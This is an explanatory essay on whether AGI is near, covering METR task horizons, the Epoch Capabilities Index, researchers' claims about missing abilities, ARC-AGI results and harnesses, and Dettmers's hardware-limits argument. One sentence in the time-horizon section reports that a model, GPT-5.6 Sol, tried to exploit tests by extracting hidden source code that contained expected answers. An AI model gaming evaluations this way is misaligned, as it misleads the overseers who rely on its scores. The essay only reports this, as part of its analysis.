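P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

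Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, k is how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The horizon measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model works, since it usually works several times faster than a person.

METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, tested in spring 2026, METR reported only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. Going from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours takes about eight doublings, which happened in about three years. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight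 hours or more, so few of them can show where a very strong model starts to fail.

In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks to its tests. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays The Information's account that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In METR's own report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that this progress is getting harder to measure.

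Requiring more reliability shortens the horizon a lot. On METR's first set of tasks, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as the forum user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. Those figures imply that k is about 0.8, and extending the curve to 99% gives a horizon of roughly half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it lacks enough short tasks to measure them, so the half-minute figure only illustrates how gently the curve falls. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives an 80% horizon of about four hours for Mythos Preview.

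These numbers also depend on the choice of tasks and the treatment of cheating. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 137 to 214 minutes when METR expanded the task set. METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated attempts to exploit the tests, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

A tenfold increase in task length may not always add the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed METR's data and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the early part of the trend less impressive, but not the growth since 2025, when the best models were already past 30 minutes.

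Naam's objection is more serious. Using data that OpenAI and Google released about work inside their companies, he estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He calculates that benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Some of this gap arises because METR's testers are new to each project and an expert might be up to ten times faster, but even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

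A constant gap would only delay the trend. At one doubling every four months, even a 33-fold gap is a delay of about 20 months. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real-work horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. If that continues, the benchmark trend is a poor guide to when AI can do whole jobs. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports another possible explanation from OpenAI, that researchers may change which tasks they give agents as the agents improve. If they hand over harder ones, success rates will understate the progress.

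No particular horizon marks the arrival of AGI. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, and says that even an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could automate all jobs. METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly have clear, automatically scored goals, while most jobs involve other people and knowledge built up over months.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

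Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* covers a wider range of abilities by combining many benchmarks into one scale. No single benchmark can track progress for long, because old ones become too easy and new ones start out too hard. The index jointly estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks.

GPT-4 scored about 126 on the index, GPT-5 scored 150, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The last two scores imply a rise of about 16 points a year. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At that rate, the horizon would double in a little under four months, close to METR's own estimate. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, a record and above the trend for reasoning models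 before Astra. Small differences between editions of the index may mean little, because Epoch has changed its statistical model (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*).

Nobody knows what score AGI would get on the index, so the index can't be used to predict when AGI will arrive. It has no human reference point for "most cognitive work", and it can only reflect abilities that benchmarks test. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that we also lack a scale on which each additional point means the same improvement, as each additional degree Celsius means the same increase in temperature. A straight line on the index is good evidence that models keep getting better, but much weaker evidence of how much better they are getting or how far they are from AGI.

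### Claims that AGI has arrived

In February 2026 Amodei rejected the idea that AGI was basically here. His informal test was that everyone in Washington would know if a country of geniuses existed in a data centre.

By September, OpenAI's leaders were claiming more. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that, at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Greg Brockman said people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model. Brockman was predicting what people will later agree to call AGI, without relying on any particular definition. Altman's August forecast of a system he would call AGI by the end of the year has the same weakness. The ARC Prize Foundation, whose puzzle benchmark OpenAI cited at the launch, replied that mastering closed puzzles doesn't prove a system is AGI.

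OpenAI's traditional definition of AGI, a system that autonomously does most economically valuable work better than humans, allows at least a rough test. In OpenAI's November figures, which run to October and include the weeks after Astra's release, its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. But the company still describes humans as central to AI research, a field where it has strong reason to make its agents work well, so by that definition it had not yet built AGI.

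## The view that a learning method is still missing

Amodei thinks pretraining, RL and in-context learning may be enough to reach AGI. Several of the field's best-known researchers disagree. They think somebody still has to discover a better way for machines to learn, and that without it even a laboratory with unlimited chips would fall short. They don't agree on which ability is missing, but their arguments share three premises:

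1. General intelligence requires some ability X.
2. Present systems lack X.
3. More training of the same kind won't produce X.

If all three were true in January 2025, OpenAI didn't know how to build AGI when Altman said it did.

### Six candidates for the missing ability

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the missing piece is a world model, an internal picture of how things work that lets an agent predict the results of its actions. Before leaving Meta in 2025, he said that scaling large language models (LLMs), such as GPT and Claude, would not produce human-level AI. In September 2026, the French outlet Alliancy reported that he still called LLMs "not a viable path".

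Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes LeCun's alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). A video model built on the same principle as a language model has to predict every pixel. JEPA compresses its input into a more abstract description and predicts only how that description will change, so it can forecast where a car is going without forecasting how each leaf behind it will move. An agent could then try out actions inside the model before taking any. A robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved unfamiliar objects on command, but such planning so far works only for fairly short, specific tasks. LeCun's startup, AMI Labs, wants to extend this planning.

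Richard Sutton told Patel in September 2025 that LLMs learn to predict what a person would say, while an animal learns what will happen when it acts. He wants agents that keep learning from the consequences of their own actions. In the 1980s he and Andrew Barto described one way to do this, temporal-difference learning, in which the learner corrects its estimate of future reward whenever the next moment is better or worse than expected. Neuroscientists later found the same algorithm at work in the brain's dopamine system, as Transformer recounts. Companies now also train LLMs on the outcomes of their own attempts, which partly addresses Sutton's criticism. But this learning starts from imitation and stops when the developer freezes the weights.

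Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the startup Safe Superintelligence, thinks the trouble is that models generalise poorly. In November 2025 he described to Patel a coding model that fixes one bug but introduces a second, then brings back the first when the user complains about the second. The same model might do very well on programming tests. He compared it to a student who has practised contest problems for 10,000 hours and is still a worse programmer than a gifted one who practised for 100. Sutskever helped start the era of scaling, but he now says the field is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He guessed that a system able to learn as people do was 5 to 20 years away.

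François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. By this definition, a system that mastered a thousand skills from an enormous training set could still have little intelligence. ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded, uses his idea in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system could meet OpenAI's standard by doing most economically valuable work and still fail this one because it learns new skills slowly.

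The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says the missing ability is reliable reasoning, especially on problems unlike those in the training data. He favours hybrid systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. His 2022 essay *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* cited a 442-author study of scaling whose conclusion called for "new approaches, rather than scale alone". He added that he and LeCun, who have often clashed, agree completely on that point.

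Altman said in a talk that he would bet there is another architecture to find, one that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on its predecessor, the LSTM. Marcus's 2026 piece, *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, calls this a significant retreat from Altman's claim of January 2025. But Altman bet only that a better architecture exists, and the present one could still be good enough to build AGI.

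Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, doesn't think one big thing is missing. In October 2025 he told Patel that AI agents weren't intelligent enough, were weak with anything other than text, couldn't use a computer well and didn't remember what people told them. He thought all of these problems were solvable and guessed that solving them would take about a decade. At least one of them, computer use, has since become less severe. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol won the video game Slay the Spire by operating a computer. The interviews with Karpathy, Sutton and Sutskever all predate the models of 2026, so they reflect the three men's views of weaker systems.

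### Why the third premise carries the dispute

People who expect scaling to work can accept that present systems have gaps. Amodei, for example, doesn't claim that Claude already learns from months on the job. Some question the first premise, that AGI requires X, because a system might do most cognitive work without it, as an aircraft flies without flapping. But the main disagreement is over whether more training will close the gaps.

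LeCun has offered a mathematical reason to think they won't. Suppose each token that an LLM writes has an independent probability e of taking the answer off course, and that no later token can bring it back. Then

P(answer of n tokens is still correct) = (1 − e)^n

If e, the chance of an error at each token, is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being right, and one of 10,000 tokens has a chance of about 1 in 22,000. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are permanent. Models trained by RL can notice a mistake and go back, and they now write chains of reasoning longer than 10,000 tokens and still arrive at correct answers. The assumption described LLMs much better in 2023 than it does now.

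Other arguments for the premise rest more on intuition. According to Transformer, there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, only a hunch that such a crude strategy couldn't be enough. Human learning gives the hunch some support, since a teenager in Florida needs only 50 hours of supervised driving before getting a licence, while Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles.

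The premise is also ambiguous. "Training of the same kind" could mean only pretraining larger models on more text, or it could include RL on new kinds of task, or even anything developers could do with a large neural network. The premise is most plausible on the narrowest reading, but it then has little bearing on when AGI will arrive, because laboratories have already moved beyond pretraining. On the broadest reading it would rule out nearly everything they are likely to try, and nobody has come close to showing that the premise is true in that sense.

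This ambiguity also affects the most quoted survey on the question. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published the report of its *2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% said that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. This is strong evidence that the scaling view was a minority position among researchers at the time, but weaker evidence about the methods of 2026. Reasoning models trained by RL had been public for only about six months when the report came out, and some respondents may have taken "current approaches" to mean pretraining alone. The question also did not cover how long it would take to find the missing part.

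### What an ARC task asks

Chollet's puzzles test the third premise unusually well because he designed them in 2019 to measure X as he understood it. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to fill each closed green outline with yellow, for example. The solver then gets a new starting grid and has to produce the finished one, with every cell correct. No puzzle requires specialist knowledge, and each uses a new rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help much.

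People find this fairly easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, says that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of the first version, ARC-AGI-1. It also reports that between two and ten members of the public tried each task in the harder ARC-AGI-2, and at least two solved it. So all the tasks are within reach of untrained people, though a typical person might not solve them all.

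More pretraining hardly raised scores on ARC-AGI-1, which went from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to about 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, despite a huge increase in training compute. Then in December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3, trained with RL to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more compute. Chollet had been right that larger pretrained models wouldn't solve his puzzles, but the method that solved them was an addition to LLM training, and OpenAI found it within about five years of his publishing the test.

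Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose faster, from about 3% for the best models in May 2025 to 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to OpenAI's own table. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that entrants to the foundation's public competition, whose programs must run offline, went from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, and that four teams passed 85%. Faisal credits symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, in which a system adjusts itself to each puzzle as it works. These methods are closer to what Marcus and Chollet recommended than to plain scaling. He also mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. A model that small can't do much other cognitive work, so success on these puzzles isn't by itself good evidence of general ability.

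### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the grids with turn-based games. The player receives no instructions and no stated goal, and has to find out by acting what the controls do and what counts as winning. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains how the score measures efficiency at learning. For each level,

score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

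The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. If that person needs 10 actions and a model needs 100, the model gets 1% for the level. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking longer doesn't lower a model's score. The foundation planned to stop a model at five times the human number of actions, where finishing a level still earns 4%. The best model at launch scored 0.37% overall (0.50% after a revision in April), which means it failed to finish most levels.

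Part of that failure came from the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves. When OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low score, it found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game afresh each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the same scale.

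Chollet accepted most of this. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he says that general-purpose settings open to every customer are fair, but harnesses built for the benchmark are not. Tests the foundation ran with Duke University support this distinction. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which people had hand-crafted a harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game, so most of the skill in the first result came from the people who wrote the harness.

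ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. Under the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction.

| Model | Reported | Standard | Provider Adapter | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March 2026 | 0.37% | – | The Decoder |
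| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% | Faisal |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% | Faisal |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – | Faisal |

News reports of Astra's launch often compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects the site's own coverage, pointing out that these results came from different harnesses. On the same harness, the scores were 62.7% and 7.8%, a gain of about 55 points in under two months. The article also notes that Astra scored 96.7% under the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than under the Standard harness at maximum effort. Keeping its working state from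 move to move evidently helped Astra more than thinking longer about each move.

The Provider Adapter gives the fairer comparison with a human player, because people don't forget their reasoning between moves. The Standard harness also tests whether a model can judge what is worth writing down, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under that harness.

### Why ARC Prize doesn't call Astra AGI

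The foundation said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't prove a system was AGI, so it didn't raise its standard after Astra's result. Its reason is that the games are small and closed. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every game has a definite goal. Real projects often have neither property. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will test whether systems can come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

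But the result counts against a strong form of Chollet's view. In spring 2026 he said that rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, and models then improved rapidly. ARC Prize says it had expected that models able to finish the games would still need more actions than people. Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels under the Provider Adapter. It worked out each game's rules and recorded them in a shorthand it had invented, without any change to its weights.

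Astra was much less efficient with money. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, which would be $139 a game even if it had covered all 135 of the benchmark's games instead of the subset used for official scores. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted.

So the third premise now looks false for learning the rules of a short, closed game. It could still be true of learning that has to last for months, or of problems where nobody can say in advance what success would look like. Sceptics can fairly point to those cases if they meant them all along. Chollet did more than most to say beforehand what would count as evidence against him, so his version has been weakened the most. LeCun's and Sutton's versions have no test of comparable standing, so they are harder to refute but also have less evidence to support them.

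### Whether a new method would arrive soon

Even if the third premise is true, AGI could still be close, because someone might find the missing method quickly. The blogger Scott Alexander argues this in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay replying to people who think AGI is far off because it needs a new paradigm.

His estimate uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb for things with no natural lifespan. If something has lasted T years, the chance that it lasts at least t more is

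P = T / (T + t)

so it has an even chance of lasting as long again. LLMs have been the leading approach for nine years, counting from the transformer in 2017. The chance that they last another three is 9/12, or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance that something as revolutionary replaces them by then. For deep learning as a whole, which Alexander dates from 2010, the 25% point comes after about five years. (The same formula gives 53% and 38% for the next ten years.) He thinks these estimates are too slow if anything, because the number of researchers has grown so much and AI systems are starting to help them.

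He adds two reasons why needing a new method wouldn't cause much delay. First, it took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but most of that time was spent scaling up, and the data centres now exist. Second, laboratories have little reason to risk trying new paradigms while LLMs keep improving. If progress stalled, he expects a few months of confusion while they tried existing proposals, after which scaling would resume.

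The history of ARC gives Alexander's view some support. Pretraining alone made almost no progress on the puzzles, but the laboratories solved them without a long delay by adding a new stage of training. If the remaining gaps are similar, he is probably right.

Alexander's estimate has a weakness: Lindy's law covers any paradigm as important as the last one, but AGI needs one that supplies X. If the next big discovery has only an even chance of doing so, the 25% chance within three years falls to about 12%. The rule also allows for very long waits. The first landmarks on his list are neural networks in the 1950s and the multi-layer perceptron in 1967, and the next is modern deep learning in 2010. In 1975, the rule would have given an even chance of a successor within eight years, but the next landmark came 35 years later.

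AI labs may also have less unused effort than Alexander supposes. One reader, commenting on Astral Codex Ten, thinks AGI companies are already working hard on every approach available to them, and asks what else Sutskever's company would be doing. Google DeepMind announced plans for large world models at the start of 2025. But the same reader agrees with Alexander that researchers won't put their full effort into the search until scaling stalls. If these companies have been looking for years without finding a replacement for LLMs, we should be less confident that a few months of concentrated effort would produce one.

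A stall might also be hard to recognise. Alexander imagines laboratories changing course when scaling stops producing gains, but a model can keep improving at code and mathematics, and earning more each year, while making no progress on X. The laboratories would then have good commercial reasons not to stop scaling and search for the missing method.

Finally, scaling may have to start over with new models. The reader who mentioned Sutskever's company also relays AI researcher Steven Byrnes's argument that RL can't turn a system trained by imitation into a true continual learner, which has to be trained that way from the start. Another reader doubts this and suspects that cost holds back continual learning more than any technical limit does. If Byrnes is right, a lab that found the method could keep its buildings and most of its chips but would have to replace its models.

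## The view that chips will stop improving first

Tim Dettmers accepts that scaling works but thinks the hardware for it is running out. He teaches at Carnegie Mellon University, works at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, and made his name with methods for running AI models on cheaper hardware. Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, argues that each further improvement in models needs exponentially more computing, which chips can no longer supply at a bearable price. Writing on 10 December 2025, he gave scaling "maybe one, maybe two more years". (A month later he disclosed that an AI model had written more than 95% of the essay's text, mostly from his dictation, so its exact wording shouldn't bear much weight.)

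### Dettmers's argument

He starts from the premise that computation is physical. A chip has to bring distant pieces of data together before it can combine them. Smaller transistors make combining data much more efficient but help less with moving it, which he says gets harder with the square of the distance. The delay along a bare wire does grow that way, but chip designers add amplifiers that bring the growth closer to linear. He says a manufacturer could easily build a chip that could perform 10¹⁹ operations a second, but no memory could supply data fast enough to keep up.

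He also thinks the transformer is close to the best possible design for such hardware. Some of its layers process each token separately, while others, called attention layers, combine information from many tokens. In his view, these layers are about the simplest ways to do those two jobs, so a new architecture would improve little on it.

Dettmers's next premise is that linear progress needs exponential resources. Physicists have to build ever more expensive colliders to test more fundamental laws, and new ideas in a crowded field mostly refine old ones, so their benefits overlap. The scaling laws show the same pattern in AI. He says chips used to improve exponentially too, which offset the growing need for resources and let developers make steady progress at roughly steady cost.

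He then claims that this has ended. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, "maxed out in performance per cost around 2018". He attributes later gains to features that engineers can add only once:

- 16-bit numbers, then 8-bit and 4-bit ones
- tensor cores, which are circuits built for matrix multiplication
- high-bandwidth memory, stacked beside the processor
- a unit that copies blocks of data while the chip computes

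Better design of whole racks and data centres still helps, but he expects those gains to run out in 2026 or 2027. After that, steady progress would require exponentially growing spending and soon more hardware than anyone could physically build.

### Why a fast chip waits for its memory

A GPU stores a small amount of data next to its arithmetic circuits and the rest further away. Dettmers points out that the caches, the small memories on the chip itself, all use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because the data has further to travel. A large model's weights don't fit in any cache, so they are stored in the separate high-bandwidth memory. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the processor can read them.

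*Making Deep Learning go Brrrr From First Principles* gives figures for Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020. The chip can read 1.5 terabytes a second from memory and perform 19.5 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers. Each number takes four bytes, so 375 billion arrive per second, and the chip can perform 52 operations on each. A program that loads each number only to double it would leave about 98% of the arithmetic capacity idle. The imbalance is greater for the A100's tensor cores, which perform 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 416 operations for each number that arrives.

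Multiplying matrices can make up for this, because the chip can use each weight many times after loading it. Whether it does so depends on how many tokens it processes together. Take a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, or 140 gigabytes in all. To generate one token for one user, the A100 would need

reading the weights: 140 × 10⁹ bytes ÷ (1.5 × 10¹² bytes per second) ≈ 93 milliseconds

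arithmetic: 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP ÷ (3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second) ≈ 0.45 milliseconds

The tensor cores would be idle more than 99% of the time. If the chip processes 208 tokens at once, it still reads the weights only once, and the computation takes as long as the reading. The model is too big for one A100, but spreading it over several shortens both times equally.

Pretraining easily reaches that number, since one batch contains millions of tokens. But a chatbot writes each answer one token at a time, so the operator needs about 200 users at once to keep this chip busy. This is why Dettmers says that serving a large model efficiently takes a large user base. The chip must also read a separate stored record for each conversation, so having more users doesn't make long conversations more efficient to serve.

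Adding chips divides up the reading of weights from memory, but the chips then have to pass messages to each other, which adds a delay. *How fast can we perform a forward pass?* estimates that a cluster of A100s could do each of a large model's matrix multiplications in a couple of microseconds. Much of that time would be the message delay, which is about 1.5 microseconds. With 160 multiplications in a row, the model would need about 0.7 milliseconds to process a token, while a person takes around 250 milliseconds to read a word. Physical limits on speed therefore still leave room for a model hundreds of times faster than a human reader.

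Dettmers is right that the gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth has widened over time. A 2023 Epoch AI analysis of AI hardware found that arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years and memory bandwidth every 4.1. At those rates, arithmetic becomes about 20 times as fast over ten years and memory about five times as fast, so a program has to do nearly four times as much work on each byte to keep the chip busy.

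### Fewer bits per number

Using fewer bits for each number is an easy way to relieve the shortage of bandwidth. Halving the bits lets the same bandwidth deliver twice as many numbers per second, so going from 32 bits to 4 delivers eight times as many. The multiplying circuits also shrink, so more of them fit on the chip.

Using fewer bits reduces precision. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 different values, eight bits 256 and four bits only 16. To make better use of those 16 values, engineers divide the weights into small blocks and store a scaling factor for each block, so a block of tiny weights can use all 16 values for tiny numbers.

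This works surprisingly well for a model that has already been trained. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, scored within about 1% of its 8-bit results after conversion to 4 bits. Pretraining is more sensitive to the choice of format. In one comparison, a rival 4-bit format needed 36% more tokens than Nvidia's to reach the same loss. Even if 4-bit arithmetic ran twice as fast as 8-bit, a developer using the worse format would save 32% of the time instead of 50%. (Nvidia has an obvious interest in how its own format performs.)

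Only two halvings remain below four bits, to two bits and then one. Dettmers has researched this trade-off, and he thinks formats below four bits would save memory only by making the arithmetic less efficient. This is the strongest part of his case, because even if he is wrong about the exact stopping point, precision can't provide another three halvings.

### Whether GPUs stopped improving in 2018

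The rest of his claim about GPUs fits the record less well. Three of the features he lists as coming after the peak came before it. Nvidia's P100 had 16-bit arithmetic and high-bandwidth memory in 2016, and its V100 had tensor cores in 2017.

Epoch AI found that the amount of arithmetic a dollar buys on AI chips doubled every 2.1 years. If that rate held from 2018 to 2025, a dollar would buy about ten times as much in 2025 as in 2018. On Dettmers's account, it should buy little more, apart from the gains from the one-off features. However, the analysis is too old to cover the newest chips, and a long-run trend can hide a recent slowdown.

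A comparison at fixed precision is a better test, because it leaves out the gains from using fewer bits. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* calculates that Nvidia's Blackwell generation does 153% more 16-bit arithmetic than the previous generation, with a smaller gain in memory bandwidth. It also finds that, for most number formats, the chip needs to do about as much arithmetic per bit loaded to stay busy as before, so the memory problem hardly worsened. But a Blackwell GPU joins two large pieces of silicon, while its predecessor, the H100, had one. The gain per piece is only about 27%, which is much closer to what Dettmers describes.

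Nvidia's 2026 generation, Rubin, is harder to reconcile with Dettmers's claim. Nvidia lists it as having 3.5 times Blackwell's speed in 4-bit training and 22 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, about 2.8 times Blackwell's. Neither gain comes from using fewer bits. Dettmers allowed that better memory and packaging could still help, "but that is it". If moving data is the main constraint, as he argues, nearly tripling the bandwidth in one generation is a meaningful improvement. But these are the manufacturer's peak figures, and without the price of a working system they don't show how much more computing a dollar buys.

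Physical limits also seem to allow further improvement. By a rough estimate, ordinary silicon processors could reach at most about 200 times the energy efficiency of recent ones at 4-bit precision. That estimate covers only arithmetic per joule, and manufacturers might hit a limit on cost much earlier.

Dettmers also overstates how much chips contributed in the past. A doubling every 2.1 years is growth of about 39% a year, while the training compute of frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. Developers got most of that growth by buying more chips and running them for longer, so their spending was already rising exponentially. If chips stopped improving, training compute would grow more slowly for the same spending, but the main sources of growth would remain. How long the growth could continue would depend on power, factories and capital.

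### How much better utilisation could add

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, answered Dettmers within days in an essay called *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Fu also leads work at the cloud company Together AI on kernels, the low-level programs that run on GPUs. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that state-of-the-art training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often use only about 20% of their chips' peak arithmetic capacity, and that inference often uses less than 10%. He adds that the models available at the time reflected older hardware, because developers had not yet trained models on huge clusters of the newest chips.

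Going from 20% to 100% utilisation would multiply the useful arithmetic by five. No real run will get to 100%, but software can close part of the gap. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (2025), a report by the chip analysts SemiAnalysis, tracked training of a GPT-3-sized model on 128 H100s during 2024. With no change to the hardware, utilisation rose from 34% to 54% at 16 bits and from 29.5% to 39.5% at 8 bits. The chip's peak speed is twice as high at 8 bits, but because utilisation was lower, 8-bit training was only about 1.5 times as fast as 16-bit training at the end of the year.

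The same report supports Fu's point about older hardware. In mid-2025 the large Blackwell systems were still too unreliable, and their software too immature, for frontier training runs. A rough calculation can combine these gains for a developer who starts with 8-bit training on H100s at 20% utilisation:

| Gain | Plausible | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation raised to 54% or 100% | 2.7 times | 5 times |
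| Blackwell in place of the H100, at the same precision | 2.5 times | 2.5 times |
| 4-bit training in place of 8-bit | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| All three | about 10 times | about 25 times |

The figures in the plausible column are based on the assumptions that moving from 8 bits to 4 helps as much as moving from 16 to 8 did, and that newer models can reach the utilisation of an older, simpler one. The second assumption may be too optimistic. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. This saves a lot of arithmetic but requires moving more data, so a developer may rightly accept lower utilisation for a cheaper run.

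A tenfold gain is large, but better utilisation can contribute its share only once, because a developer who has gone from 20% to 80% can't double utilisation again. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues assume, all the gains in the table together equal 12 to 17 months of growth. That is close to the one or two years Dettmers gave. Fu shows that the easy gains were further from running out than they appeared, but better utilisation alone can't sustain progress for a decade.

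Inference appears to have more room to improve, since raising utilisation from 5% to 100% would be a twentyfold gain. This matters for training too, because reinforcement learning uses much of its compute to generate attempts. But low utilisation also follows from Dettmers's argument, because a chip generating one token at a time is mostly waiting for memory. Better software can fill some of that time by handling more requests together. Filling the rest would require more memory bandwidth or a different kind of model.

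### An earlier forecast, and the year since the essay

Dettmers had already predicted in a forum comment that chips would reach several physical boundaries "within a couple of years", after which models would not improve much further. These were the size of atoms, the heat a surface can shed, the speed of light and errors in printing tiny structures. The comment dates from about 2020, since he says in it that he had written on the subject five years earlier, and his blog post on why the singularity is nowhere near appeared in 2015. By his prediction, chips should have reached these boundaries by about 2022.

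He expected at most two more orders of magnitude of capability, perhaps with help from mixtures of experts and from chips the size of a whole silicon wafer. Between the A100 and Blackwell, 16-bit arithmetic per GPU rose only about eightfold, well within the limit he predicted, and he was right that mixtures of experts would become important. But he thought communication between chips would severely limit the size of clusters, and developers now train on tens of thousands of GPUs at once. His forecast about chips was fairly good, but the conclusion he drew from it about AI was wrong, because models have improved enormously since 2020.

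The 2025 essay's forecast runs to the end of 2027, so it is too early to call it wrong. Dettmers suggested that Google's then-latest Gemini model might signal a plateau. A year later, in November 2026, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was still rising. The index can't show how much of the rise came from better chips, more chips or better training methods. If much of it came from methods, Dettmers could still be right about the limits of GPUs, but those limits would matter less for AGI.

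He allows for this in his essay, warning that small companies with better ideas might overtake laboratories with more hardware. His own team did something similar on a small scale. *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (Dettmers, 2026) describes a method that needs 19 GPU-days to generate practice data from a company's private code. A fairly small model trained on that data works on the code about as well as the larger model that generated the data. However, this mostly reduces the compute needed for existing abilities, and it gives little evidence on whether low-compute methods can extend the frontier.

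### What the chips would have to achieve

Even if GPUs stopped improving in 2027, AGI would be impossible only if it needed more compute than developers could reach by then. Dettmers's essay never estimates how much it needs. His earlier writing compared computers with the brain. A contributor to the forum discussion *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"* objected that this reasoning suits whole brain emulation much better than AGI, because an AI system doesn't have to copy everything a brain does.

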